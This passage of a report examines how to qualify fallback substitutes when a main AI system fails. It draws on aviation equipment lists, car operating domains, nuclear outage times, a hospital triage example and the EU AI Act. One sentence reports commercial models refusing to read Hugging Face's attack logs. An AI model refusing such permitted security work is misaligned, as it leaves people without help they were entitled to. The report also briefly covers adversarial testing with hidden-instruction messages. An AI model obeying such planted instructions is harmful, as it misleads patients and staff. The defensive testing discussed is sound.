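The remark limits the flight to below about 24,000 feet. At or above that height, US rules require this equipment, or a suitable alternative, on aircraft that must navigate by a common type of radio beacon. The master list has only the phrase "As required by 14 CFR", which refers to the US aviation regulations. The FAA prohibits that wording in an airline's own list, where conditions must be specific. A dispatcher can easily check whether a planned flight stays below 24,000 feet. An AI operator that writes "use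 the small model where appropriate" gives its staff a condition as unspecific as the one in the master list.

Some entries also carry an (M) or an (O). An (M) requires a maintenance procedure before the flight, such as locking a faulty valve shut. An (O) requires a change in how the crew or dispatcher plans or operates the flight. For example, if a satellite navigation unit is out of order, the dispatcher may have to file a route along standard airways. The hospital's equivalent of an (M) procedure would be to remove the small model's access to the prescribing system before the model starts. An (O) procedure could be to tell nurses to read every message from patients who left hospital that week.

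The FAA also wants evidence before it adds an item to the list. An applicant has to explain what takes over the item's function, how much work this adds for the crew, how it affects the aircraft in an emergency, and what the next most critical failure would be. That next failure is easy to forget when planning an AI fallback. A hospital running on its small model, for example, should know what it will do if the medicines database fails next.

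Two faults that are acceptable on their own can be unacceptable together. If one fault requires a jet to stay below 24,000 feet, the jet usually burns more fuel, so a second fault that limits its usable fuel could leave it unable to reach its destination safely. The FAA expects airline staff to consider such combinations, including further failures during the flight.

Deadlines keep a temporary fault from becoming the normal state of the aircraft. An airline can extend a category B or C deadline once on its own, for no longer than the original interval. It should inform the FAA within 24 hours. A similar deadline might have made Bing's engineers act sooner on their two-week capacity shortage.

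The minimum equipment list applies only until take-off. If something fails in the air, the crew follows the flight manual and emergency checklists. An AI operator likewise needs both a list of functions that may start on the substitute and handover rules for tasks already in progress. Crews must have direct access to the minimum equipment list before take-off, and the FAA does not accept access by telephone, radio or data link. A hospital that keeps its fallback table only on the network could lose access to it during an incident when staff need it.

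An aircraft's distance measuring equipment can fail without affecting the landing lights. But a single language model may perform every function in a message service, and if it fails, all of them may need substitutes at once. The hospital therefore has to check sets of entries as well as single ones.

### Shrinking a car's operating domain

Whether a driverless car can operate safely depends on its surroundings as much as on its parts. Its *operational design domain* is the environment in which it can drive safely. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car-industry standards organisation, gives road type, weather and traffic as examples. Defining a domain reduces what the developer has to prove, because the safety argument only has to cover driving inside it. But the developer must also ensure that the car won't leave the domain, and *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports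 the Safety Argumentation* presents four general strategies for doing so.

A domain that engineers set for a fully working car may be too large for a damaged one. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposed shrinking the domain while the car drives, to match the abilities it still has. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), a review of such designs, describes how this one works. Health monitors check the car's components, and a manager program uses their results to work out the current restrictions. Another program checks whether the car is inside the restricted domain. A supervisor then selects how the car should operate, which can include an emergency manoeuvre.

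Suppose a car can normally detect an obstacle 150 metres ahead, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 5 m/s². It can stop within that distance from about 130 km/h. If a sensor fault cuts its detection range to 50 metres, the highest safe speed falls to 72 km/h, or to about 53 km/h on a wet road that halves its braking. A car on city streets could finish its trip within these limits. On a motorway where other traffic is doing 120 km/h, it would have to leave at the next exit or pull over. Without the speed restriction, the engineers would have to choose one response for both places, and a precautionary stop would strand the city car unnecessarily.

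The method works only if the monitors detect the fault. If dirt on a camera triggers no alarm, the domain stays at full size. Engineers also can't write a domain for every combination of faults, since 20 components that can each work or fail have more than a million combinations. They can instead base the restrictions on a few abilities, such as how far ahead the car can detect objects.

Help from people could be one of those abilities. During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's cars kept driving up to junctions where the traffic lights were out, even after the remote staff had fallen behind. If the software had counted prompt replies from staff as an ability, it could have removed such junctions from the domain once replies took longer than, say, two minutes, and the cars could have parked before reaching one.

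*Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's thesis at the University of Waterloo, reports a proof of concept, which shows that the design is feasible but not that it prevents accidents. The 2020 review argues that monitoring should be an integral part of how a car runs, so that it can adapt its tactical decisions to its remaining abilities.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) formally defines the terms, which would help engineers who want software to check a restriction. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) combines the domain with estimates of uncertainty during operation and cites a version of the idea for autonomous railways.

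### A time limit from a risk calculation

Nuclear plants can derive their time limits for repairs from a calculated rise in risk. A US reactor's licence sets the minimum equipment that must work for the reactor to run safely. *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications* (2021), a draft paper by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), restates the rule that if the plant falls below that minimum, its operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the licence permits. The remedy usually includes a repair deadline, called the *allowed outage time* (now officially the "completion time").

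A plant that wants a longer deadline can support its request with a formula from NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011):

Δ*P* = (*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *T*

Here *F*₀ is the normal yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core, *F*₁ is the frequency while the equipment is out of service, and *T* is the length of the outage in years. Δ*P* is the extra probability of core damage from one outage. For a permanent change to the deadline, NRC considers an increase small if it is below one in a million. For a one-time change, it can accept up to one in 100,000 if the plant takes effective measures to reduce the added risk. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. These thresholds come from the 2011 edition, which NRC revised in *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).

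Suppose the normal frequency is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and losing an emergency generator raises it to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in a million per week, so the outage reaches the threshold after about a week. If a second failure made the difference ten times as large, the outage would reach the threshold in about 17 hours. The 2011 guide therefore requires plants to identify and restrict dangerous combinations of equipment outages.

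How long an outage can safely last may also depend on its cause. Suppose each of two generators fails to start 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures affect both. If engineers take one out for routine maintenance, the other still has about a 1% chance of failing. If the first is out because it broke, the chance that the second has the same fault is about 10%. The guide requires plants to calculate the two cases differently. An AI operator could likewise allow its substitute less time after an unexplained failure than during planned maintenance, until engineers have ruled out a shared cause.

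A limit on each outage doesn't limit the total risk over a year. In the example, ten week-long outages would add a risk of one in 100,000 over the year, so under the guide, plants also check the change in average risk.

Shutting down a reactor carries risks because the fuel still needs cooling after shutdown. Operators may therefore compare the risk of shutting down with that of continuing to run. But if every option is dangerous, under the guide they should look for ways to reduce the risk before extending the deadline. The same principle applies to the common argument that a poor AI substitute is acceptable because having no service would be worse.

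### The hospital's table

The hospital can use the same formula with missed messages in place of core damage. At the error rates in the earlier example, its small model misses two urgent messages a day and its main model misses 0.6, a difference of 1.4. If the hospital accepts one extra missed message per incident, the small model can run for 1 ÷ 1.4 days, or about 17 hours.

Keyword rules need a different time limit because they use up the nurses' reading time. By the earlier calculation, the rules can run for about four hours from the start of the day. If the nurses read every message unsorted, they can continue for about 1.4 hours before the small model has to take over.

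The table shows what the hospital might allow. Apart from these time limits, its entries are judgements that a real hospital would have to check with its own staff and through its own tests.

| Function | Small model | Fixed rules | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort urgent messages | With limits: 17 hours | With limits: 4 hours, then small model | With limits: 1.4 hours, then small model |
| Answer questions about parking and opening hours | Permitted | With limits: stored answers that staff checked that day | With limits: reply next working day |
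| Summarise a record for a doctor | With limits: doctor keeps the record open | With limits: copy out medicines and allergies only | Permitted: doctor reads the record |
| Book an appointment | With limits: non-urgent, and patient confirms | Permitted: form showing free times | Permitted: by telephone |
| Renew a prescription unchanged | Off | With limits: same drug and dose, repeats remaining | Permitted: by a doctor |
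| Answer a question about a dose | Off | Off | With limits: as far as nurses' time allows |
| Change a prescription | Off | Off | Permitted: by a doctor |

Fixed rules are sometimes a better substitute than the small model. To renew a prescription unchanged, for example, software only has to check the drug, the dose and the number of repeats the doctor approved. Fixed rules can do this reliably, while a model might misread the request or alter the dose.

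Following aviation's practice, any function missing from the table should be off. Otherwise, a newly added function could run on a substitute before anyone has considered its hazards.

Each limited entry needs its full envelope behind it. The one for sorting messages by keyword might look like this.

| Condition | Keyword rules for sorting urgent messages |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Text in English, without photographs or attachments |
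| Users | Adult patients; others see a request to telephone |
| Load | Up to 42 messages an hour |
| Duration | 4 hours from the start of the day |
| Permissions | May flag messages; may not answer, close or delete them |
| Staffing | Nurses who can read 150 messages that day |
| Exit | Switch to the small model when the nurses can read only about four more messages for each hour left in the day |

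The exit condition is more exact than the four-hour limit because it measures the nurses' remaining time. The small model flags about four messages an hour, so the nurses must reserve enough time to read those messages for the remaining hours. If twice as many messages arrive during the outage, they reach the exit condition after about 1.8 hours. If the incident begins at noon on a normal day, they reach it after about five hours, because fewer hours remain to cover. The hospital should confirm well before then that the small model is working. If it isn't, running the rules for a full day would require extra staff to read about 260 more messages.

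The 17-hour limit is harder to enforce, because the nurses would miss far more urgent messages with the small model switched off. The hospital has to reduce the risk instead. Checking unflagged messages at random would hardly help. The nurses have time to read 54 more messages a day, but if they picked them at random from the 904 that the small model left unflagged, they would find a missed urgent one only about once every eight days. Bringing in more nurses, or telling patients to telephone about anything serious, would probably do more.

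Entries that are safe separately can also be unsafe together if they need the same staff. Suppose the nurses have to answer 30 dose questions a day, each taking as long as reading two messages. They then have time to read only 90 flagged messages, but the small model sends them 96.

The hospital can't rehearse every combination of these entries, so, like Bing, it should choose a few complete settings and test those. One setting could cover the loss of the main model and another the loss of all models. A third could cover a security breach, when the hospital has to turn off even the rule for renewing prescriptions because an intruder may have altered the records.

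### What free text does to the envelope

An operating envelope is as hard to define for free text as a safe set is, because nobody can list every message patients might write. Even *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which derives the conditions from data, mainly cites work on cars and aircraft. For a language model, the operator has to rely on proxies, such as the type of task, the tools the model may use, and detectors of unfamiliar input.

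Task types are useful for planning, but a single message can involve more than one. A patient may write, "Where can I park? I can't walk far because my chest has been hurting since this morning." Software that labels this as a question about parking will send it to a substitute that the hospital approved only for parking. The label usually comes from another model or from keywords, so it is sometimes wrong. If the software mislabels 1% of 300 medical messages a day, three of them will reach a substitute that nobody approved for medical questions. The hospital can reduce this risk by checking every message for urgency before it assigns a task type, though the check will also miss some urgent messages.

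Limits on tools are firmer because software outside the model can enforce them, though they can't stop a harmful reply. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a model that can read records and send email can email one patient's record to another patient.

A detector of unfamiliar input typically compares a new message with those engineers used to test the substitute, and sends the message to a person if it differs too much from them. This may catch a message in an unexpected language or computer code. It is less likely to catch a familiar sentence with one important change. "I took one tablet this morning" and "I took ten tablets this morning" are almost identical, so a detector that measures overall similarity could easily classify both as normal. Attackers can also write messages that look ordinary.

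The detector's false alarms also use up staff time. If it sends the nurses 6% of the 904 messages the small model left unflagged, they have 54 more to read, which takes up all their remaining capacity. Many of the extra messages may come from people who write unusually, such as patients using a second language. These patients might get more careful attention when the nurses have time, but they might also wait longer on busy days.

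Some changes appear only across many messages. After news of a contaminated medicine, hundreds of patients may ask about the same drug in ordinary sentences. A detector that examines each message separately may find nothing unusual, even though the substitute's tests included only a few such questions. The hospital can monitor the mix of subjects and the share of messages that the small model flags. If that share rises to 15% from its usual 10%, staff should check whether the substitute is still inside its envelope. However, a model that overlooks a new kind of emergency will not flag more messages, so a steady share is only weak evidence that the substitute is still inside its envelope.

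The idea of shrinking a domain as abilities disappear transfers best where software can detect the loss. If the medicines database goes offline, the hospital's software can immediately turn off every function that needs it. It is much harder to detect that a model has become worse at inferring what a text implies but doesn't state, perhaps because its supplier changed it without changing its name. The hospital should therefore approve one exact version where the supplier allows this, and suspend the approval after any change of version or instructions until somebody has repeated the tests.

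## What evidence should be required before a fallback is permitted?

Under the hospital's function table, a small model may sort urgent messages for up to 17 hours when the main model fails. This entry rests on the assumptions that the small model finds 90% of urgent messages, that it will be running when the hospital needs it, that it can handle all the traffic, and that somebody will notice if it stops doing the job. *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a fallback that nobody has evaluated as "a different product".

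Before an operator permits a fallback, it should have evidence for seven claims.

| Claim | Test | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute is good enough for the function | Replay of old cases, then shadow running | Run 300 old urgent messages through the small model |
| It stays good enough during an incident | Replay of past incidents with injected faults | Repeat the test with the medicines database disconnected |
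| It is independent of what broke the main system | Injected faults in each shared component | Cut off the main provider, its login service and the network, one at a time |
| The switch works | Timed drills | Disconnect the main model at night without warning the staff |
| The substitute can carry the load | Load test | Send three times the usual 42 messages an hour, to allow for retries |
| It resists attack | Adversarial tests | Send messages containing hidden instructions |
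| Someone will notice when it leaves its operating envelope | Planted errors | Send messages in Spanish and time the staff's response |

In a *replay*, engineers run old requests through the substitute and compare its answers with what turned out to be right. In *shadow running*, the substitute receives copies of live requests, and the software records its answers without using them. In *fault injection*, engineers break something on purpose, such as a database connection.

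Tests should cover the substitute together with the people who check its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records. Two of the agents had similar accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, because the second agent's stated confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. An operator short of staff would choose the second agent because it needs less review.

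Switching off one provider is too weak a test of whether a fallback is independent, because providers can share a dependency. According to tianpan.co, a configuration bug at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude together for about three hours in November 2025. A customer with contracts for all three could have passed every test that disabled one of them and still lost all three that day.

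GitLab publishes its procedure for switching the provider behind its code suggestions. An engineer switches to the backup model by typing one command in Slack. A drill would show how long this takes, whether the engineer on duty has permission, and what happens if Slack is down too. tianpan.co recommends cutting off the main provider in a test copy of the system. It predicts that many teams will find that the automatic switch works but they can't turn off less important features, so the backup receives all the traffic at once and fails. A load test can't reproduce the rush of other customers to the same backup provider, so the operator needs reserved capacity or its own machines to guard against it.

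A security test is only informative if its attacks work much better on unsafe systems than on safe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares skilled attack campaigns with fixed lists of questions. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, while an unsafe system gives a harmful answer to one listed question in 1,000 and a safe system to one in 2,000. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of system provides no evidence when it fails. The hospital should therefore try its attacks on a model known to be easy to fool. If they fail there too, the test is too weak.

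Operators often neglect to test whether anyone will notice a problem. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept returning normal success codes (tianpan.co). Pan (2026) describes a case, perhaps an illustrative one, in which a dashboard showed for six months that a fallback was handling 0.5% of requests when it was actually handling 38%. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) distinguishes between failures that a chain of language models detects but doesn't recover from and failures that end in "false assurance". Planting errors helps operators tell these apart, because they know exactly what their monitors should have caught.

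### How many clean trials are enough?

Some errors should almost never happen, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday. For these, the operator can look for a long run of trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

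*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them at 20 urgent messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 | 3 days |
| Above 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 days |

A substitute has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure.

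One failure doesn't have to end the test, but the operator then needs more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. The operator should choose one of these plans before testing starts, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad substitute several chances to pass. For example, 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two would each rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. A substitute that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, but about a 9% chance of passing if the operator can extend the test to 473 and then 628 trials.

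The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) avoids this problem. It estimates the chance that the next request will cause a kind of failure testers haven't seen yet. Its upper bound on that chance allows for repeated checks, so testers can stop as soon as the bound falls below their chosen limit.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Chatrath and colleagues don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases. If the hospital rewords 60 messages five times each, the resulting 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 60 independent ones, which could rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

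If several errors are critical, each needs its own limit. In the theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that a system can have a better total score than another and still be worse on the error that matters most. Lonkar also warns that 95% confidence in each result doesn't give 95% confidence in all of them together. To be 95% confident about five errors at once, the hospital could test each at 99% confidence, which raises the number of error-free trials needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 459.

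A clean result is also weak evidence if testers did not look carefully for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If nobody with medical training read the small model's replies, 299 trials without a reported error prove very little.

Counting successes can't establish every claim. If the substitute stayed up through the main model's last ten outages, the chance that the next outage disables both could still be as high as 26%. At two staff drills a year, the hospital would need about 30 years to complete 59 drills. To judge whether the two systems fail independently and how well staff perform, it has to rely more on understanding what could go wrong and varying the drills to cover those possibilities.

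Very rare harms are even harder to rule out. Kaur's calculations cover a test of 520 questions that finds no harmful answers. Suppose that, before the test, a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. The test lowers the chance that the rate is 1% from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of the higher rate falls only to about 44%. At such low rates, the operator would usually do better to restrict what the substitute can do than to run a slightly longer test.

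### How much worse may the substitute be?

The small model will miss some urgent messages, so the hospital has to establish how much worse it is than the main model. In a *paired comparison*, both models process the same cases. Suppose the hospital uses 300 old urgent messages and gets these results:

| | Small model finds it | Small model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Main model finds it | 267 | 24 |
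| Main model misses it | 3 | 6 |

The models disagree on 27 messages. If *b* is the number that only the main model finds, *c* the number that only the small model finds, and *n* the total, the loss from switching is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 7 percentage points. An approximate 95% upper bound on the loss is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

which comes to 9.8 points. The earlier 17-hour limit treated the 7-point loss as exact. With a loss of 9.8 points, the hospital would reach one extra missed message after about 12 hours, so this test supports a 12-hour limit.

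The comparison also identifies the 24 urgent messages that would be missed because of the switch. If most of them come from people writing in a second language, the hospital can send those patients' messages straight to a nurse. The six messages that both models miss suggest that the models' errors are not independent. The small model misses 10% of urgent messages overall, but two-thirds of those that the main model misses, so it would be a poor check on a main model that is misbehaving.

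*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared old and new versions of commercial models. In all nine combinations of upgrade and test, the new version was reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others. The paper also cites measurements on open-weight models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. Testers should therefore run each message several times but count the repeated runs as one case.

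The largest loss an operator will accept is called a *non-inferiority margin*, a term from drug trials. The substitute passes if the upper bound on its loss is below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides such a test for comparing two models on the same data when cases come in groups, such as several messages from one patient.

Drug regulators have two ways to choose a margin. One is to require a new drug to keep a share of the old drug's proven benefit over a placebo, typically at least half under US guidance, according to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*. The other is to ask how much loss patients would accept. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* says researchers should use the narrower of the two margins.

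The first method would set far too loose a margin for the hospital. Without any sorting, the nurses would find about 15% of urgent messages in a full day, so the main model's benefit is 82 percentage points. A substitute that kept half of that benefit would find 56% and miss nearly nine urgent messages a day. The hospital's own limit of one extra missed message per incident gives a margin of 5 points for a full-day incident or 12 points for a ten-hour one. The small model would meet only the 12-point margin.

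Small accepted losses add up when an operator compares each new substitute only with the last one. Suppose the hospital replaces its small model every year and each time accepts one that is 3 percentage points worse. After four replacements, the model finds 78% of urgent messages instead of 90%, even though every replacement passed its test. Medical researchers call this *biocreep*. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying the margin at least partly to the original evidence for the reference drug. The hospital should compare every substitute with one fixed standard. Losses also add up within a single request. If messages pass through translation, summarising and sorting, and each step loses 2% of the urgent ones, the three steps together lose about 6%.

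Careless testing can make a substitute look better than it is. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing the new one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A substitute model can also pass wrongly if routing software sends some of its test requests to the main model without reporting it. The operator should check the logs to see which model answered each request, and should also verify that the logs are accurate. When Hu and colleagues corrected records they had deliberately corrupted, about a third of the conclusions about quality and cost changed.

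### Why ordinary traffic misleads

On an ordinary day, 980 of the hospital's 1,000 messages are not urgent, so software that never flagged anything would classify 98% of messages correctly. The main model raises false alarms, so it classifies only about 95% correctly. A hospital that judged substitutes by their accuracy on ordinary traffic could therefore prefer one that never flags urgent messages.

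Drug researchers say a trial lacks *assay sensitivity* if it can't tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. *Through the looking glass* points out that such a trial may wrongly find a new drug as good as the old one, because every treatment looks the same. European regulators suggest including a placebo group where possible, but withholding a proven treatment is often unethical. Operators of AI systems can run this check without harming anyone by testing a deliberately bad substitute on old messages, and if it passes, they need a harder test.

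Ordinary traffic also has the wrong mix of cases for testing a fallback. Suppose the small model finds 95% of urgent messages that name a symptom but only 60% of those that imply one. If one in seven urgent messages only implies a symptom, the model finds 90% of urgent messages overall. But a fault may send it mainly the messages that the main model couldn't handle. If half of the urgent ones only imply a symptom, it finds 77.5%.

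A better test set starts with past incidents. The hospital can collect messages sent during outages and surges, along with those that its safety classifier blocked. If it has had few incidents, it can recreate the conditions with ordinary messages by removing a database, delaying replies or cutting off part of the text. It should also add messages written to fool the model.

The hospital then needs to know which messages were urgent. If it uses only messages that nurses read at the time, it will miss urgent ones that the main model never flagged, and the main model will look almost perfect. Nurses should also label a sample of the unflagged messages, and doctors can check whether those patients soon needed emergency care. Lonkar recommends that two people label each critical item separately and that somebody settle their disagreements.

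The test set should contain a larger share of rare and dangerous cases than real traffic does, because a random sample would include too few. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that three small models' failures on mathematics problems followed patterns, so testers can learn more by concentrating on the areas where failures occur. To estimate the overall failure rate, they then have to weight each kind of case by how often they expect it in an incident.

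Once developers use test results to improve the substitute's instructions, they can no longer use the same messages to prove that it works. Chatrath and colleagues therefore divide the cases into two sets. Developers use the first set to choose the settings, then freeze them and test on the second. If they change anything after seeing the second set's results, they need new cases. All messages from one patient should stay in the same set, since they may resemble one another. Requests that time out or return unreadable answers count as failures because they don't help the patient.

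### When does the evidence expire?

A test result applies only to the version of the substitute that was tested, under the conditions of the test. Some changes invalidate only part of the evidence, so the operator doesn't always have to repeat every test.

| Change | What the operator should repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the substitute | Quality, incident and security tests |
| New version of the main model | Paired comparison and handover tests, and the check for shared components |
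| New prompt (the standing instructions to the model) | Quality, answer-format and security tests |
| New data source | Incident tests with that source missing or wrong, and security tests |
| New group of users | Quality tests on their messages, and load tests |

After a change, the operator should keep the old version available or turn the function off until the new test is complete. For example, if the hospital starts to accept messages from parents of sick children, its evidence about adults doesn't show whether the small model recognises an emergency in a baby. The hospital can still use the model for adults while testing it for children.

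Evidence also becomes less reliable over time, even if the system stays the same. Patients ask about new medicines, and a test set from July contains few messages about flu. tianpan.co advises teams to test their fallbacks on a schedule as well as after every prompt change. For the hospital, six months might be a reasonable limit on the age of evidence, with a shorter limit if shadow running shows that its messages have changed.

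Repeating the tests is expensive mainly because people have to judge the answers. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how to replace the model in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. They had people judge a limited number of answers and used those judgements to correct for errors in automatic scoring of the rest. An operator could do the same each time a substitute changes, but people would still need to judge some answers from the new version, because the earlier correction may be wrong for it.

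### A safety case for the small model

A *safety case* is a structured argument that something is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The hospital's might begin with this claim: "For up to 12 hours, the small model can sort English messages from adult patients and miss, on average, no more than one extra urgent message per incident." The evidence below is invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
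|---|---|---|
| It finds enough urgent messages | Loss of at most 9.8 points on 300 old messages | The messages come from one season |
| It still does so during an incident | No greater loss with the medicines database disconnected | The hospital has had only two real incidents to replay |
| It is independent of the main model | It kept working when engineers cut off the main provider and the internet | Both models need the hospital's power and message store |
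| The switch works | 60 automatic switches without a failure, and two night drills | Two drills say little about the staff |
| It can carry the load | 126 messages an hour for 12 hours | Nurses' reading time is still limited |
| It resists attack | Attacks that fooled a weak model did not change its sorting | Attackers may find new methods |
| Staff will notice a problem | They found the planted errors within 30 minutes | Real errors may be less obvious |

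The last column gives a reviewer something definite to challenge. The reviewer should also look for evidence that supports several steps at once. If the 300 messages are badly labelled, for example, the first two steps both fail.

Critics can reasonably object that the hospital tested each step separately, under conditions it chose, but a real incident may break several at once. The network could be slow while messages are doubling and the most experienced nurse is away. Even if the seven steps were independent and each were 95% likely to hold, all seven would hold only about 70% of the time. Gabrielson made a similar objection to fallbacks in his AWS article.

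The hospital can answer part of this objection by using the small model on live messages for one hour a month and having the main model reread them all afterwards. Over a year, the small model would miss about 0.8 urgent messages that the main model would have flagged at once, and those patients would wait roughly an extra hour. But the hospital would test the switch, the staff and the model together 12 times a year. These tests still wouldn't reproduce an unexpected fault, so the case also needs a time limit and exit conditions.

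Gabrielson himself accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. When an airport's display boards fail, staff write the flights on whiteboards. These are hard to read and may contain mistakes, but passengers still have to find their gates.

### How strict should the rule be?

The strictest rule would forbid any substitute that had not qualified in advance. Its main advantage is that nobody has to set a safety standard during an incident, when, as tianpan.co warns, there will be pressure to keep the service running "on whatever model responds". Operators know that their main model will fail sooner or later, so they have time to prepare for an ordinary outage.

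This strict rule would have worked badly for Hugging Face in July 2026, when commercial models refused to read its attack logs and it used GLM 5.2 instead, which it may not have tested for such work. Under the rule, its staff might have spent days reading the logs by hand while stolen credentials still worked. The rule would also be very hard for small operators to meet. A clinic with two urgent messages a day would need about four years to collect 2,995 of them, and if its patients suffer more without the service than with a mediocre substitute, the rule does harm.

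Another approach is to require more evidence when an error could do more harm or would be harder to undo. For questions about parking, staff might read 59 sample answers. For sorting urgent messages, the hospital would need the whole safety case. For changing prescriptions, the hospital could not realistically collect enough evidence, so the function would stay off. Lonkar's scheme has a level between approval and refusal, in which the software proposes an answer and a person verifies the critical parts. A substitute with promising but thin evidence could start at that level.

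The weakness of this approach is that operators grade the harm their own services could cause, and they save money by grading it low. Someone outside the team that runs the service should therefore set the grade before seeing any test results. The grader should also be careful about calling an error reversible, because the pharmacy can correct a mistaken refund only if somebody finds it. With those precautions, proportionate evidence is the better rule for incidents an operator can foresee, because it requires the most testing where patients or customers could be harmed most.

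Unforeseen incidents need a separate, narrow exception. A named person could authorize an operator to run an unqualified substitute with fewer functions for a limited time, subject to a review afterwards. The hospital might let its chief medical officer approve an untested model to sort messages for four hours, without access to prescriptions. She should record why stopping would be worse. She also needs a deputy who can decide when she is unreachable.

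The hospital can prepare for such a decision without knowing which model it will need. If it keeps its labelled messages and testing software somewhere an incident is unlikely to reach, staff can run an unfamiliar model on 300 messages in a few minutes. This will show them if the model misses a third of the urgent messages, but not whether it resists attack or can handle the load for four hours.

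The review should happen within days, while staff remember what happened and can still contact patients whose messages the model missed. The hospital should also use it to decide whether to qualify the substitute properly or forbid it. If the same kind of incident happens again, the hospital can no longer call it unforeseen, so the emergency authority should not cover it.

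## What do laws, regulators and standards require?

Few rules written for AI require operators to have a fallback, and fewer require them to test one. The most specific duties cover particular machines, such as insulin pumps and aircraft. Among the more general texts, EU regulations bind everyone they cover. Regulators' guidance is usually not binding, though a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect the supervisor to question it. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

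### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that sort emergency patients, select job applicants or score credit. The hospital's message sorter could be high-risk, but the pharmacy's refund agent probably isn't. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which supplies a system under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If the hospital bought its sorter from a software company, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

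Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fallback is therefore optional, and a provider could instead make the main system more reliable, as Gabrielson prefers.

Article 15 constrains a provider that builds in a fallback. The system must perform consistently throughout its life, so a substitute that found half as many urgent messages as the main model would be hard to justify. The system must also resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change its performance, including an attacker who disables the main model to force a switch to a weaker one.

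Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to override its output and halt it "in a safe state", as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. For the hospital, switching off the model isn't safe by itself if nurses then face more unsorted messages than they can read. The provider arguably has to plan for what happens after the halt, but Article 14 doesn't require the function to continue.

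If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the EU AI Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Neither article requires anyone to supply a replacement, so a hospital could lose its sorting system as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and have to find its own substitute.

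### Is a switch a substantial modification?

A provider must show through a *conformity assessment* that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before supplying it. In its wording before the 2026 amendments, Article 43 requires a new assessment after any *substantial modification*. Nobody could complete one during an outage, so it matters whether switching to a substitute counts as a substantial modification.

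Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the software company described the small model in that assessment, tested it and stated when it would take over, the switch was planned and so is not a substantial modification, even if the small model is worse.

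An unplanned switch is riskier. Recital 128, which explains the rule, gives a change of software architecture as an example of one that may affect compliance, and replacing the model that makes every decision seems at least as significant. The definition in Article 3 covers every kind of system and leaves out changes that the provider planned. This exclusion therefore applies even to systems that don't keep learning after release, though some lawyers might object that Article 43 expressly exempts planned changes only for systems that do.

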